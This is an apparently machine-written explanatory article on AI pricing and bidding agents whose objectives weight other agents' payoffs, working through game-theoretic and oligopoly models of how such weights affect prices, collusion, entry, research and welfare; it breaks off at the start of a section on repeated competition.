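# AI agents whose objectives include other agents' payoffs: effects on competition, collusion and welfare

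## What it means for an agent's objective to include another agent's payoff

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions for a person or firm, its operator, to score as high as possible on some objective. An operator might use an agent to set prices, bid in auctions or claim a share of common computing capacity. The simplest objective counts only what the operator earns. If the objective also counts what someone else earns, the agent will sometimes give up its operator's money so that another party makes more. Economists have long modelled people this way, using the term social preferences. CORE Econ's *Social preferences*, part of an online economics textbook, applies the term to anyone whose utility depends on what happens to others as well as on their own payoffs. A benefit to others raises an altruistic person's utility and may lower a spiteful person's.

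Suppose two online shops sell the same headphones and let AI agents set their prices. The first agent's reward is its own shop's profit. The second agent's reward is its own shop's profit plus half of its rival's. A price cut by either agent would raise its own shop's profit by 100 and lower the other shop's by 250. The first agent makes the cut because its reward would rise by 100. The second leaves its price alone because its reward would change by 100 − ½ × 250 = −25. Neither reward includes the money shoppers would save from a lower price.

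### The weighted objective

Let $\pi_i$ stand for agent *i*'s material payoff, meaning what the agent or its operator actually earns before any concern for others comes in. With two agents, the objective is

$$u_i = \pi_i + \lambda\,\pi_j$$

where λ, the weight on others, is how much one unit of the other agent's material payoff counts when a unit of the agent's own counts 1. At λ = 0 the agent is selfish, at λ = 1 it has equal concern for both, and at a negative λ it will pay to make the other worse off. For a positive λ there is a handy exchange rate: the agent gives up one unit of its own whenever the other gains more than 1/λ units. The second shop's agent, at λ = ½, needs a gain of more than two.

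With many agents each pair gets its own weight:

$$u_i = \pi_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \lambda_{ij}\,\pi_j$$

The weights can differ between pairs of agents. An agent could put a weight of ½ on one rival's payoff and zero on another's, and $\lambda_{12}$ need not equal $\lambda_{21}$. The index *j* can stand for a seller, a customer, or all customers taken together.

Many authors give each agent a single weight on others' rewards and divide it evenly among the other agents. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) defines each agent's objective as its own reward plus λ/(*n*−1) times the sum of the others' rewards, where *n* is the size of the group. When λ = 1, the average of the others' rewards counts as much as the agent's own, so in a group of five each other agent's reward gets a weight of ¼. If λ = −1 for every agent, the objectives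 add up to zero and the game is pure conflict. If λ = *n*−1 for every agent, all agents have the same objective.

The formula requires payoffs in a common unit. If one agent's reward is in euros and another's in clicks, the value of λ means very little. The agent also has to know or estimate what the other earns. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that it does, which is fair in a simulation but a strong assumption for a pricing agent that can see a rival's price and not its costs.

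An altruist could weigh either the other agent's payoff or the other's *objective*, which may itself include concern for the altruist. In *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, Jamison (2011) argues for weighing the objective, because someone who is glad when a friend is happy cares about the happiness and not just the friend's income. He concedes that firms probably care only about other firms' profits. With two agents, the choice makes little difference. If each adds *b* times the other's objective to its own payoff, with *b* below 1, solving the two equations gives a weight of λ = *b* on the other's payoff. With three agents, feedback between the objectives changes the weight, so that placing ¼ on each of the other two objectives is equivalent to placing λ = ⅓ on each of their payoffs.

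### Converting between conventions

The literature uses several formulas for an objective that includes another agent's payoff, and the same number can mean quite different things in each. Multiplying a whole objective by a positive constant doesn't change the agent's choices, so any of these formulas can be converted by dividing it by the coefficient on the agent's own payoff. The coefficient on the other agent's payoff is then its weight relative to the agent's own.

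A common form is a mixture, (1−*w*) times the agent's own payoff plus *w* times the other's, which gives λ = *w*/(1−*w*). *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) instead mixes an agent's own cost with the *group total*. When that total is a plain sum, it includes the agent's own cost, so that cost has a weight of (1−α) + α = 1 and everyone else's has a weight of α. A parameter of 0.5 therefore means that the agent weights others' outcomes equally with its own in the first form, but half as much in the second. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds α times the group total to the agent's own payoff. As α grows without bound, λ approaches 1 but never reaches it.

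| Objective | Weight λ on each other agent | Setting that gives λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| (1−*w*) · own + *w* · other | *w*/(1−*w*) | *w* = ⅓ |
| (1−α) · own + α · group total | α | α = ½ |
| own + α · group total | α/(1+α) | α = 1 |
| cos θ · own + sin θ · other | tan θ | θ ≈ 26.6° |

The angle in the last row is a social value orientation, which psychologists use to measure how much weight a person gives to others when dividing resources. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) builds it into a self-driving car that meets a pedestrian. The car considers only its own objective at 0°, both objectives equally at 45°, and only the pedestrian's at 90°. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) uses the same formula for game-playing agents but replaces the pedestrian's objective with a summary of all the other players' rewards.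 If that summary is an average, each other player's reward has a weight of tan θ divided by the number of other players, relative to the agent's own reward.

*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) uses the angle differently, so the tangent rule does not apply there. The angle is a target for how rewards should split between the agent and the rest of its group, and the agent loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target. Suppose the target is 45°, an even split, and the agent's reward is 4 while the others average 6. Reducing the others' average to 4 would remove the penalty, whereas an agent with a positive λ would not count that change as an improvement.

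### Where a weight comes from

An AI system can come to put weight on another agent's payoff in four ways, which differ a good deal in how visible the weight is. The most visible is a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, so a designer who adds other agents' rewards to that number chooses the weight λ directly. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) credits Peysakhovich and Lerer with an early version, a weighted sum of an agent's own reward and that of others.

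An operator can specify the objective more loosely by telling a language model in ordinary words to look after a partner's margins as well as the firm's own. The instruction gives no numerical weight for the partner's margins, so one has to infer the weight from the model's behavior.

A weight might also be a disposition left by general training. A language model learns from human writing and from people's judgements of its answers, and it may come out inclined to split things evenly or to avoid harming whoever is across the table. In that case the operator didn't ask for the weight and may not know about it. (Researchers have also fine-tuned language-model sellers on moral objectives, which is the same thing done on purpose.)

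Finally, the weight may come from outside the agent, through shared ownership or a shared supplier. Under common ownership, investors hold shares in competing firms and gain when either firm does well, so a manager who serves them has a reason to count both firms' profits. A supplier that provides pricing agents to two competitors and tunes them to raise the clients' combined profit gives each agent a λ of 1 on the other client's profit, even if neither client intended this.

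When the weight an agent puts on another agent's payoff isn't specified, an observer has to infer it from behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis show that watching a single group of agents generally leaves their underlying rewards ambiguous, even if the observer already knows the weights. Watching each agent in at least two suitably different groups identifies the rewards up to a constant, with or without knowledge of the weights. Reusing a bad estimate is risky because, in their experiments, trying to build a more altruistic agent from reward estimates that still included the original agents' social attitudes could produce adversarial behaviour.

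### Motives that resemble a weight

**Reciprocity** is the easiest to confuse with a weight. The selfish shop agent might also refrain from the price cut, because it expects the rival to retaliate next week. In a one-time encounter, however, the selfish agent cuts its price, while the agent with λ = ½ still doesn't. In a deeper kind of reciprocity, the weight itself changes. Jamison describes a model by the economist David Levine in which how much a player cares about others depends on how much they care about him, so λ becomes a function of the other side's λ. Jamison leaves this out of his own model to see how much a fixed weight can explain, and most work on AI agents with mixed rewards also keeps the weight fixed.

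**A joint reward for a team** produces the same choices as λ = 1 when the reward is the sum of the members' payoffs. If one company runs both headphone shops, an agent that maximises their combined profit is maximising what its operator earns. But if the shops have separate owners, the same reward will sometimes lead an agent to give up some of one owner's profit to increase the other's.

**Inequity aversion** is a dislike of unequal outcomes. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) models it as a penalty, so that the agent's objective is its own payoff minus β times the amount by which it is ahead. This equals (1−β) times its own payoff plus β times the other's, so an agent that is ahead acts like an altruist with λ = β/(1−β). If the same penalty applies when the agent is behind, λ becomes negative in that case. With β = ⅓ in both directions, λ is ½ when the agent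 is ahead and −¼ when it is behind, which makes it generous to poorer agents and spiteful to richer ones. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* treats altruism and inequity aversion as separate motives, giving its agents one bonus when others' rewards rise and another for equality.

***Homo moralis*** is the least familiar of these. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull introduced the name for an agent that considers what would happen if others acted as it does. With two players the objective is

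$$(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

where *x* is the agent's own strategy, *y* is the other's, and κ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of morality. The other player's payoff appears nowhere. Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, reads the second term as the answer to a question in the spirit of Kant: how would I do if the other player behaved as I do? For larger groups, *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) has each of the others switch to the agent's strategy with probability κ, independently, and takes the agent's expected payoff. Nobody really switches. As *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* points out, though, the mathematical effect resembles that of a false belief that one's own choice influences the other's.

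The prisoner's dilemma shows how this differs from altruism. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the other player cooperates, and λ and κ are both 0.6.

| Choice | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Own payoff if both chose this | Altruist's objective | *Homo moralis* objective |
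|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 + 0.6 × 3 = **4.8** | 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = **3.0** |
| Defect | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 + 0.6 × 0 = **5.0** | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = **2.6** |

The altruist defects and *homo moralis* cooperates. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) gives the general thresholds for cooperation, which for these payoffs are λ ≥ ⅔ and κ ≥ ½. An altruist weighs the harm that defecting does to its partner, whose payoff falls from 3 to 0, while *homo moralis* weighs how much of its own payoff would vanish if the partner defected too, a fall from 5 to 1. With other payoffs, the order of the thresholds can reverse or the two can coincide. In CORE Econ's version of the game, about two farmers and a pesticide, the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and both thresholds are exactly ½.

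Altruism and morality differ more sharply in coordination problems. Suppose two firms each pick a technical standard, earning 2 apiece if both pick the better one, 1 apiece if both pick the worse one, and nothing if they differ. If the other firm is on the worse standard, no amount of altruism makes switching worthwhile, because switching alone hurts both. *Homo moralis* switches once κ passes ½. But when choices are continuous, the two motives can be impossible to tell apart. Alger and Weibull show that altruists and moralists with equal parameters satisfy the same first-order condition at a symmetric equilibrium, and in their public-good example they contribute identical amounts. Prices and quantities are continuous choices, so a seller trained to be moral in this sense may well behave like one that is altruistic toward its competitors.

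### Equilibrium, markets and collusion

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can improve its own objective by changing only its own choice. Changing λ changes the agents' objectives, and therefore which outcomes are equilibria, even though the material payoffs stay the same. Researchers usually predict behaviour with the weighted objective and then judge the result by material payoffs. Chen and colleagues do this explicitly, because how well a system performs doesn't depend on how its members feel about it.

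One can also build altruism into the definition of equilibrium instead of the objectives. In a Berge equilibrium, each player's opponents jointly do the best they can for that player. This gives mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) found in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* that if players may rank the outcomes in any order, the only efficient decision rules a planner can implement among them are dictatorships, where one fixed player always gets their favourite outcome. The research on AI agents mostly puts the altruism in the objective and keeps Nash's definition of equilibrium.

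Economists use two basic models of a market with few sellers. In quantity (Cournot) competition, sellers choose how much to sell, and the total determines the price. In price (Bertrand) competition, sellers choose prices and buyers choose among them. If the products are identical and the sellers have the same constant costs, undercutting pushes the price down to cost. If the products differ somewhat, each seller keeps some customers when it charges more, so prices settle above cost.

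In Jamison's example, two sellers with no costs choose how much to supply, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity. Selfish sellers supply ⅓ each, so the price is ⅓. If both sellers also want to beat each other, to a degree equivalent to λ = −⅔, they supply 3/7 each and the price falls to 1/7. They still earn equal profits, but less than before.

Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. Total welfare is consumer surplus plus all the sellers' profits. In the selfish case, the sellers earn 2/9 between them and consumer surplus is also 2/9, so total welfare is 4/9. The highest total welfare possible in this market is 1/2, at a price of zero.

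Collusion means that sellers, or other agents, sustain an outcome that is better for them and worse for a third party than the competitive outcome. It is tacit if they do so without communicating. A supracompetitive price is one above the one-shot Nash equilibrium price of selfish sellers, which here is ⅓. The sellers' joint profit is greatest at a price of ½. Selfish sellers can't hold that price in a single encounter, because each would gain by selling a bit more. Two sellers with λ = 1 can hold it without communicating or making threats, because it maximises each seller's objective.

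### Rivals, or everyone affected

Giving a seller equal concern for others has opposite effects depending on whether the others are only rival sellers or also include consumers. In Jamison's market, both agents could put a weight of 1 on each other's profit alone, or they could put a weight of 1 on consumer surplus as well.

| Payoffs in each seller's objective | Price | Sellers' joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
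|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit only | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Own and rival's profit | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Own profit, rival's profit and consumer surplus | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When agents care about their rival's payoff but not the buyers', buyers are worse off and total welfare is lower than when agents are selfish. Buyers get the entire surplus when agents care about everyone's payoff. That outcome, shown in the bottom row, may not suit an operator, because its agent earns it nothing, and both firms would lose money if they had any fixed costs.

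The term "social welfare" can hide this distinction. Apt and Schäfer define it as the sum of the players' payoffs, which is a natural choice in game theory. But in a Cournot market the players are the firms, so the "social optimum" has a higher price than the Nash equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer also find that no finite α makes that optimum an equilibrium, which fits the conversion above, since a finite α always gives a λ below 1. A reader who skims this result could easily mistake a finding about the firms' joint profit for one about the public good.

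Chen and colleagues make the same distinction, but start from collusion. They discuss earlier work on congested networks, where coalitions of users minimise their combined costs and can leave the network as a whole worse off. They call this "local" altruism, because members weigh each other's costs as much as their own and ignore everyone else's. The description also fits a price cartel well.

Some designs include a wider set of agents. *Be Considerate* (2021) gives an agent "caring coefficients", ranging from selfish to selfless, that weight how its actions change the prospects of others who later act in the same environment. Rivero-Wildemauwe includes buyers in a different way. His traders choose a strategy before they know whether they will buy or sell, so a trader who imagines everybody acting alike counts the whole gain from trade, not just the seller's part. When every trade is worth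 making, even a very small κ is then enough for full efficiency, whereas altruists need a fairly large λ.

If a pricing agent is instructed to be considerate towards other agents, the payoffs it takes into account depend on which other agents are in the market. The instruction covers shoppers if they use their own agents to buy, but if they buy for themselves, the only other agent may be the competitor's.

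## Theory of one-off competition: when a weight on rivals raises prices and when it lowers them

A positive λ kept the headphone shop's agent from cutting its price, because the cut would have hurt the other shop. With other products, the same weight can lower prices. When a console maker cuts its price, the studios that make games for the console earn more, so an agent that gives weight to their profits has an extra reason to cut.

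How far prices move, and who pays, depends on the kind of competition. In a single encounter, agents cannot punish or reward each other later, so any change in price comes only from their objectives.

### Sellers that choose quantities

Two agents sell the same product for their operators. A unit costs 20 to make, and the price is 32 minus the total quantity. The algebra needs only the difference between the highest willingness to pay and the unit cost, which is *A* = 12. If the sellers supply $q_1$ and $q_2$, each unit earns a markup over cost of $A - q_1 - q_2$, and seller 1's objective is

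$$u_1 = (A - q_1 - q_2)(q_1 + \lambda q_2)$$

Selling a little more earns seller 1 the markup on the extra units. It also lowers the price of everything already on sale, which costs seller 1 an amount proportional to $q_1$ and its rival an amount proportional to $q_2$. Seller 1 counts the rival's loss at the rate λ, so it expands until

$$A - q_1 - q_2 = q_1 + \lambda q_2$$

A selfish seller ignores the last term and sells more. If both sellers have the same λ, each sells *q* = *A*/(3+λ).

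| λ | Total output | Markup | Profit of each seller | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 6.86 | 5.14 | 17.6 | 23.5 | 58.8 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

Raising λ from 0 (selfishness) to 1 (equal concern) increases the two sellers' joint profit by 4 and costs buyers 14. The step from 0.5 to 1 adds only about 0.7 to joint profit but accounts for 5.5 of the buyers' loss.

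Spite lowers the price, as it did in Jamison's market. At λ = −1, total output is 12, so the price equals cost and the sellers earn no profit. Buyers get a surplus of 72, which is the most this market can produce for buyers and sellers combined.

The weights may also differ. If seller 1 has λ = ½ and seller 2 is selfish, seller 1 sells less, 2.4, and seller 2 sells more, 4.8. Seller 1's operator earns 11.5, instead of the 16 it would earn if both sellers were selfish, and its rival earns 23. If seller 1 has λ = 1, it sells nothing. Its selfish rival supplies the monopoly quantity of 6, and buyers pay the same price as they would if both sellers had λ = 1.

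With *n* sellers, each putting λ on every other seller's profit, the same steps give

$$q = \frac{A}{n + 1 + \lambda(n-1)}$$

The price is the same as with *n*/(1+λ(*n*−1)) selfish sellers. Five sellers with λ = ½ compete like 1.67 selfish ones, and their markup of 4.5 is higher than the 4 that two selfish sellers would charge. However many sellers are added, this effective number stays below 1/λ, so at λ = ½ the market is always less competitive than a selfish duopoly. The limit exists because each agent gives every rival the full weight. If each agent instead divides a total weight of ½ evenly among its rivals, as in Villin and Dimitrakakis, the effective number is *n*/1.5 and grows without limit.

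A weight on rivals may also keep new sellers out. Suppose one seller has the market to itself and earns 36. A selfish newcomer would earn 16 after entering, so it enters if the fixed cost is below 16. If both have λ = ½, the newcomer would earn 17.6 but would also count half of the 18.4 that the incumbent loses, so it enters only if the fixed cost is below about 8.4. *Free Entry in a Cournot Market* (2024) studies this problem for existing firms with shared owners that are deciding whether to enter a new product market. In most cases, more overlap between their owners lowers welfare, both by softening competition and by reducing entry, and too few firms enter. The main exception is an industry where unit costs fall substantially with scale, because having fewer firms then saves a lot of money.

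### Sellers that choose prices

With identical products, equal costs and price competition, a weight λ on the rival's profit has no effect on prices until it reaches 1. Suppose two sellers both charge 6 above cost and split sales of 6 units, earning 18 each. With λ = ½, each has an objective of 18 + ½ × 18 = 27. A seller that undercuts by a penny takes every customer and leaves its rival with nothing, so its objective rises to almost 36. Undercutting still pays at λ = 0.9, where sharing the market gives an objective of 34.2. In general, a seller's objective equals (1+λ)/2 of the joint profit if it shares the market and almost all of the joint profit if it undercuts slightly, so undercutting pays at any price above cost whenever λ is below 1.

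When λ is exactly 1, each seller is indifferent to which of them makes the sale. Any common price between cost and the monopoly price is then an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict a single price.

The finding that a weight below λ = 1 has no effect on prices assumes that a seller that undercuts its rivals can serve the whole market. In *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, Kreps and Scheinkman studied selfish sellers that first decide how much to produce and then compete on price. Under mild assumptions about demand, the only equilibrium outcome is that of quantity competition. Agents that sell hotel rooms or seats on a flight are in roughly that position, since they can't add rooms or seats when a price cut brings in more customers. The quantity table is probably the better guide for them, although Kreps and Scheinkman's sellers put no weight on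 one another.

Most competing products aren't identical, and then even a small weight moves the price. Suppose each seller has no costs and sells

$$q_i = a - p_i + \gamma p_j$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, is how many sales a seller gains when its rival raises its price by one unit. When seller 1 raises its price, some of its lost customers go to seller 2, and seller 1 counts a share λ of what they pay there. The loss of customers then hurts less, and the equilibrium price is

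$$p = \frac{a}{2 - \gamma(1+\lambda)}$$

Vives (2020), in *Common ownership, market power, and innovation*, gives a general formula for a seller's margin. As a share of its price, the margin is 1/(η − λ(*n*−1)ε), where *n* is the number of sellers and λ is the weight each puts on a rival's profit. When a seller raises its price by one per cent, it loses η per cent of its own sales and each rival gains ε per cent. The margin rises steadily with λ, because a seller that values its rivals' profits is less deterred from raising its price by the prospect of losing customers to them.

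The gap between identical and differentiated products looks like a contradiction, but one turns gradually into the other. To compare markets fairly, let *a* = 12(1−γ), so that buyers stop buying at a common price of 12 whatever γ is and the price that maximises joint profit is always 6. The equilibrium prices are then:

| Products | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose substitutes (γ = 0.5) | 4.00 | 4.80 | 5.71 | 6.00 |
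| Close substitutes (γ = 0.9) | 1.09 | 1.85 | 4.14 | 6.00 |
| Near-identical (γ = 0.99) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 1.01 | 6.00 |
| Identical | 0 | 0 | 0 | anything from 0 to 6 |

When each agent puts a weight λ of ½ on its rival's profit, buyers of near-identical products lose about a tenth of a unit, while buyers of loose substitutes lose nearly a whole unit. As λ approaches 1, the order reverses and buyers of near-identical products lose by far the most. A modest weight on the rival's profit may therefore do little harm where price competition is fierce, but a shared supplier that tunes two clients' agents to maximise their combined profit would end that competition completely.

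### Products that buyers use together

The effect of a weight changes sign when the products are complements, meaning that buyers want them together. Suppose a camera body is useless without a lens, one agent prices the bodies, another prices the lenses, and neither firm has any costs. Buyers take 12 − $p_1$ − $p_2$ sets. Seller 1's objective is

$$u_1 = (12 - p_1 - p_2)(p_1 + \lambda p_2)$$

This is the quantity-competition objective with prices in place of quantities, so it has the same solution, a price of 12/(3+λ) for each part. A weight on the other seller therefore reduces the price, rather than the amount for sale as in the earlier market.

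| λ | Price of a set | Sets sold | Profit of each seller | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 6.86 | 5.14 | 17.6 | 13.2 | 48.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

When one seller's higher price also reduces the other's sales, selfish sellers charge more than is good for either of them, because each ignores the sales the other loses. A positive λ makes each seller count those losses, so prices fall and both firms and their customers gain. At λ = 1, the agents still agree on the joint monopoly price, which is above the efficient price but better for everybody than two separate markups.

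The seller profits are identical to those in the first table, so an observer who sees profits rise after two agents begin to care about each other can't tell from that alone whether buyers gained or lost. The observer also has to know whether a price cut by one firm takes customers from the other or sends customers to it. In practice both effects may exist between the same two firms, for example when they sell competing phones and license patents to each other. Vives cites a finding by Geng and colleagues that common owners help firms at different stages of production take account of patents that complement each other.

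### A weight on buyers

An agent that competes with substitutes can also be kept from raising prices by a second weight, this time on its customers. Let μ be how much a unit of consumer surplus counts in each seller's objective. In the quantity market, consumer surplus is half the square of total output, so a small increase in output benefits buyers in proportion to $q_1 + q_2$. Adding μ times that benefit to the seller's calculation gives

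$$q = \frac{A}{3 + \lambda - 2\mu}$$

Setting μ = λ/2 cancels the harm exactly, and the sellers behave as if they were selfish. Setting μ = (1+λ)/2 brings the price down to cost, where total welfare is highest. With λ fixed at ½, the results are:

| μ | Total output | Profit of each seller | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.86 | 17.6 | 23.5 | 58.8 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
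| 0.5 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 46.1 | 69.1 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| 1 | 16 | −32 | 128 | 64 |

Buyers need only half the weight that the rival gets because a lower price benefits them on both sellers' units. When seller 1 lowers the price by one unit, its rival loses *q* and buyers gain 2*q*. For the same reason, a selfish seller needs only μ = ½ to reach full efficiency. With *n* sellers, the efficient μ is (1+λ(*n*−1))/*n*, which is 0.2 for five otherwise selfish sellers.

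Going past the efficient value wastes money, as the last row shows, and an agent that cares about buyers but ignores its rival can go far past it. If λ = 0 and μ = 1, each agent gives buyers' gains the same weight as its own operator's profit and gives the rival's profit none. Each supplies 12 units, the price falls to 8, which is 12 below cost, and each operator loses 144. Buyers gain 288, exactly what the two operators lose, so the market produces no net benefit, compared with 64 when both agents were selfish. This happens because each agent counts the full benefit of its lower price to buyers but not the rival's loss. Giving the rival's profit equal weight as well brings the price back to cost, as in Jamison's market.

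An operator would have trouble putting μ into practice. A firm can sometimes find a competitor's profit in the competitor's accounts, but nobody publishes consumer surplus, and estimating it requires knowing how buyers would have responded to prices the firm has never charged. Firms may still have some reason to count it. Vives notes that shareholders are also consumers and that high prices may hurt them, so outside a perfectly competitive market their interests don't give the firm one simple objective.

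### How the weight entered economics

Francis Edgeworth wrote about a weight on others' interests in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), long before anyone applied it to firms with shared owners. He called it the coefficient of effective sympathy and, according to Vives, used it for consumers who trade with each other. In 1973, Cyert and DeGroot put a similar term, the "coefficient of cooperation", into a model of competing sellers.

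Their coefficient resembles an older idea in oligopoly theory, the conjectural variation, which is a seller's belief about how its rivals will respond when it changes its output. Escrihuela-Villar's *A Note on the Equivalence of the Conjectural Variations Solution* shows that the two approaches can produce the same outcomes in a symmetric market where sellers choose quantities. In the two-seller example, a selfish seller that believes its rival will add *v* units for every unit it adds expects each extra unit to lower the price by 1 + *v*. It then chooses *A*/(3+*v*), as would a seller with λ = *v*. A seller that expects its rival to match every increase therefore acts like one with equal concern. Someone who sees only the quantities can't distinguish concern for the rival from a mistaken belief about how it will react.

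The weight became a practical tool when economists applied it to firms that own parts of each other or share investors. Bresnahan and Salop (1986), in *Quantifying the competitive effects of production joint ventures*, proposed a modified version of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the standard measure of market concentration. The ordinary index sums the squares of the firms' market shares, so it is 0.5 for two equal firms and 0.2 for five. The modified index adds to this sum, for each firm and each of its rivals, the product of their shares multiplied by the weight the firm puts on that rival. For *n* equal firms that all put weight λ on each other, it equals (1+λ(*n*−1))/*n*. With λ = ½, five firms have a modified index of 0.6, higher than the 0.5 for two selfish firms, which matches the earlier result that the five compete less.

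That left the question of where λ comes from. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, derived it from shareholdings. In their model each investor cares about the profit of a whole portfolio, and a manager maximises an average of the investors' portfolio profits, giving more weight to investors with more control. *A Nash in Nash model of corporate control and oligopolistic competition* writes the resulting weight that firm *j* puts on firm *k* as

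$$\lambda_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\, s_{ik}}{\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\, s_{ij}}$$

where $s_{ik}$ is investor *i*'s share of firm *k*'s profits and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the investor's control over firm *j*. (This γ has nothing to do with the one in the demand formula.) The numerator is large when the people who control *j* own a lot of *k*.

Suppose there are two firms and two investors, and each investor owns 80 per cent of one firm and 20 per cent of the other. If the 20 per cent stakes carry no control, each manager answers only to the main owner, and λ = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If control is proportional to ownership, each manager also answers in part to the minority investor, who owns most of the rival, and λ rises to 0.32/0.68 = 0.47. In the quantity market, the markup rises from 4 to 4.6 in the first case and to 5.1 in the second, even though the investors' profit shares are the same in both.

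A weight can exceed 1. If an investor who fully controls one firm owns 20 per cent of it and 40 per cent of its competitor, the formula gives λ = 2, so the manager should value the competitor's profit twice as highly as the firm's own.

The results therefore depend heavily on the assumption about control, which nobody has settled. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, lists how ownership translates into control among the open problems, nearly two decades after he co-wrote the original model. An AI agent with an explicit λ in its reward avoids this particular problem, but economists studying how much common ownership has affected real markets still face it. They include Ederer and Pellegrino (2025), who model its effect on US welfare in *A Tale of Two Networks*.

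### Research that benefits competitors

So far, a weight on a competitor has harmed buyers unless the agent also counted buyers' interests. López and Vives (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, found an exception that needs no weight on buyers. Firms often learn from each other's research, for instance through published patents or staff who change jobs. A selfish firm does too little research because it ignores what its competitors learn from it. A firm with a positive λ counts part of its competitors' benefit.

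In the model each firm chooses an output and an amount of research at the same time. Its unit cost depends on its own research plus a fraction β of everybody else's, where β = 0 means that competitors learn nothing and β = 1 means that they learn everything. Raising λ then has two effects. Firms hold back output to protect each other's prices, as before, but they also do more research for a given output, which lowers costs and makes them want to sell more. The balance depends on β:

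- When spillovers are low, both research and output fall as λ rises. Firms that sell less have less to gain from a lower unit cost, so restricting output also discourages research.
- At intermediate levels, research rises but output still falls.
- When spillovers are high, costs fall by enough for output to rise as well.

Buyers gain only if output rises. With linear demand, research increases with the weight λ when the spillover level β is above 1/(1+*n*), which is one third for two firms. Output increases with λ only under a stricter condition, which depends on how cheaply research reduces costs. If demand is sufficiently convex, a higher λ reduces both research and output however high the spillovers are.

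All three outcomes can occur in the market with *A* = 12. Each seller now spends ¾*x*² on an amount *x* of research, which lowers its own unit cost by *x* and its rival's by β*x*.

| β | λ | Research by each seller | Total output | Profit of each seller | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 10.3 | 17.6 | 52.9 | 88.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 20.9 | 35.9 | 77.7 |
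| 0.7 | 0 | 4.3 | 12.9 | 27.6 | 82.7 | 137.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 12.2 | 33.1 | 74.2 | 140.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.8 | 14.4 | 34.6 | 103.7 | 172.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 48.0 | 128.0 | 224.0 |

At β = 0.7 the weight raises total welfare but hurts buyers, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on whose payoffs a regulator includes. In this example, a small positive λ raises total welfare once β passes about 0.61, but buyers don't benefit until about 0.82. At β = 1 the price falls from 17.6 to 16, but the sellers' markup rises from 7.2 to 12 because unit costs fall by more than the price. A regulator who looked only at margins would wrongly conclude that the weight hurt buyers.

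Profits increase with λ in every pair of rows, and López and Vives prove that this is always true in the symmetric equilibrium of their model. Firms therefore have a reason to tie their interests together even when this hurts everyone else, provided that the arrangement binds them. If a higher λ lowers research, it must also lower output and harm buyers, because costs are then higher and competition is weaker. Buyers may still lose even if a higher λ increases research.

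Vives reports similar results when firms sell differentiated products and compete on price. The best weight is then highest when the products either don't compete at all or are almost identical. In the first case, λ can't weaken competition and only encourages useful research. With almost identical products, competition is so strong that λ adds little market power, much as in the near-identical row of the price table. The best weight also tends to be higher when rivals can see each firm's research before choosing their outputs or prices.

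It is doubtful that many real industries meet the condition for buyers to gain. Vives cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that spillovers between US firms average about 0.4 to 0.5, with large differences between industries. In one of López and Vives's simulations, with six firms and linear demand, a positive weight λ begins to raise total welfare when spillovers β reach 0.4 but doesn't benefit buyers until β reaches 0.91. The parameters are illustrative, so the comparison is loose, but it would put an average industry at or just above the threshold for total welfare and far below the threshold for buyers. Gains are even less likely in concentrated markets. In another simulation, with constant-elasticity demand, no positive weight is beneficial when there are fewer than five firms.

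## Theory of repeated competition: whether caring about a rival makes collusion easier

In a single encounter, selfish sellers can't hold a collusive price, because each would gain by undercutting it. Most sellers compete repeatedly, though, so a price cut today may start a price war tomorrow. If both sellers fear a price war enough, they can keep prices high without communicating or caring about each other. A positive λ makes undercutting less tempting, but it can also weaken the threat of a price war.

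### Collusion by threat

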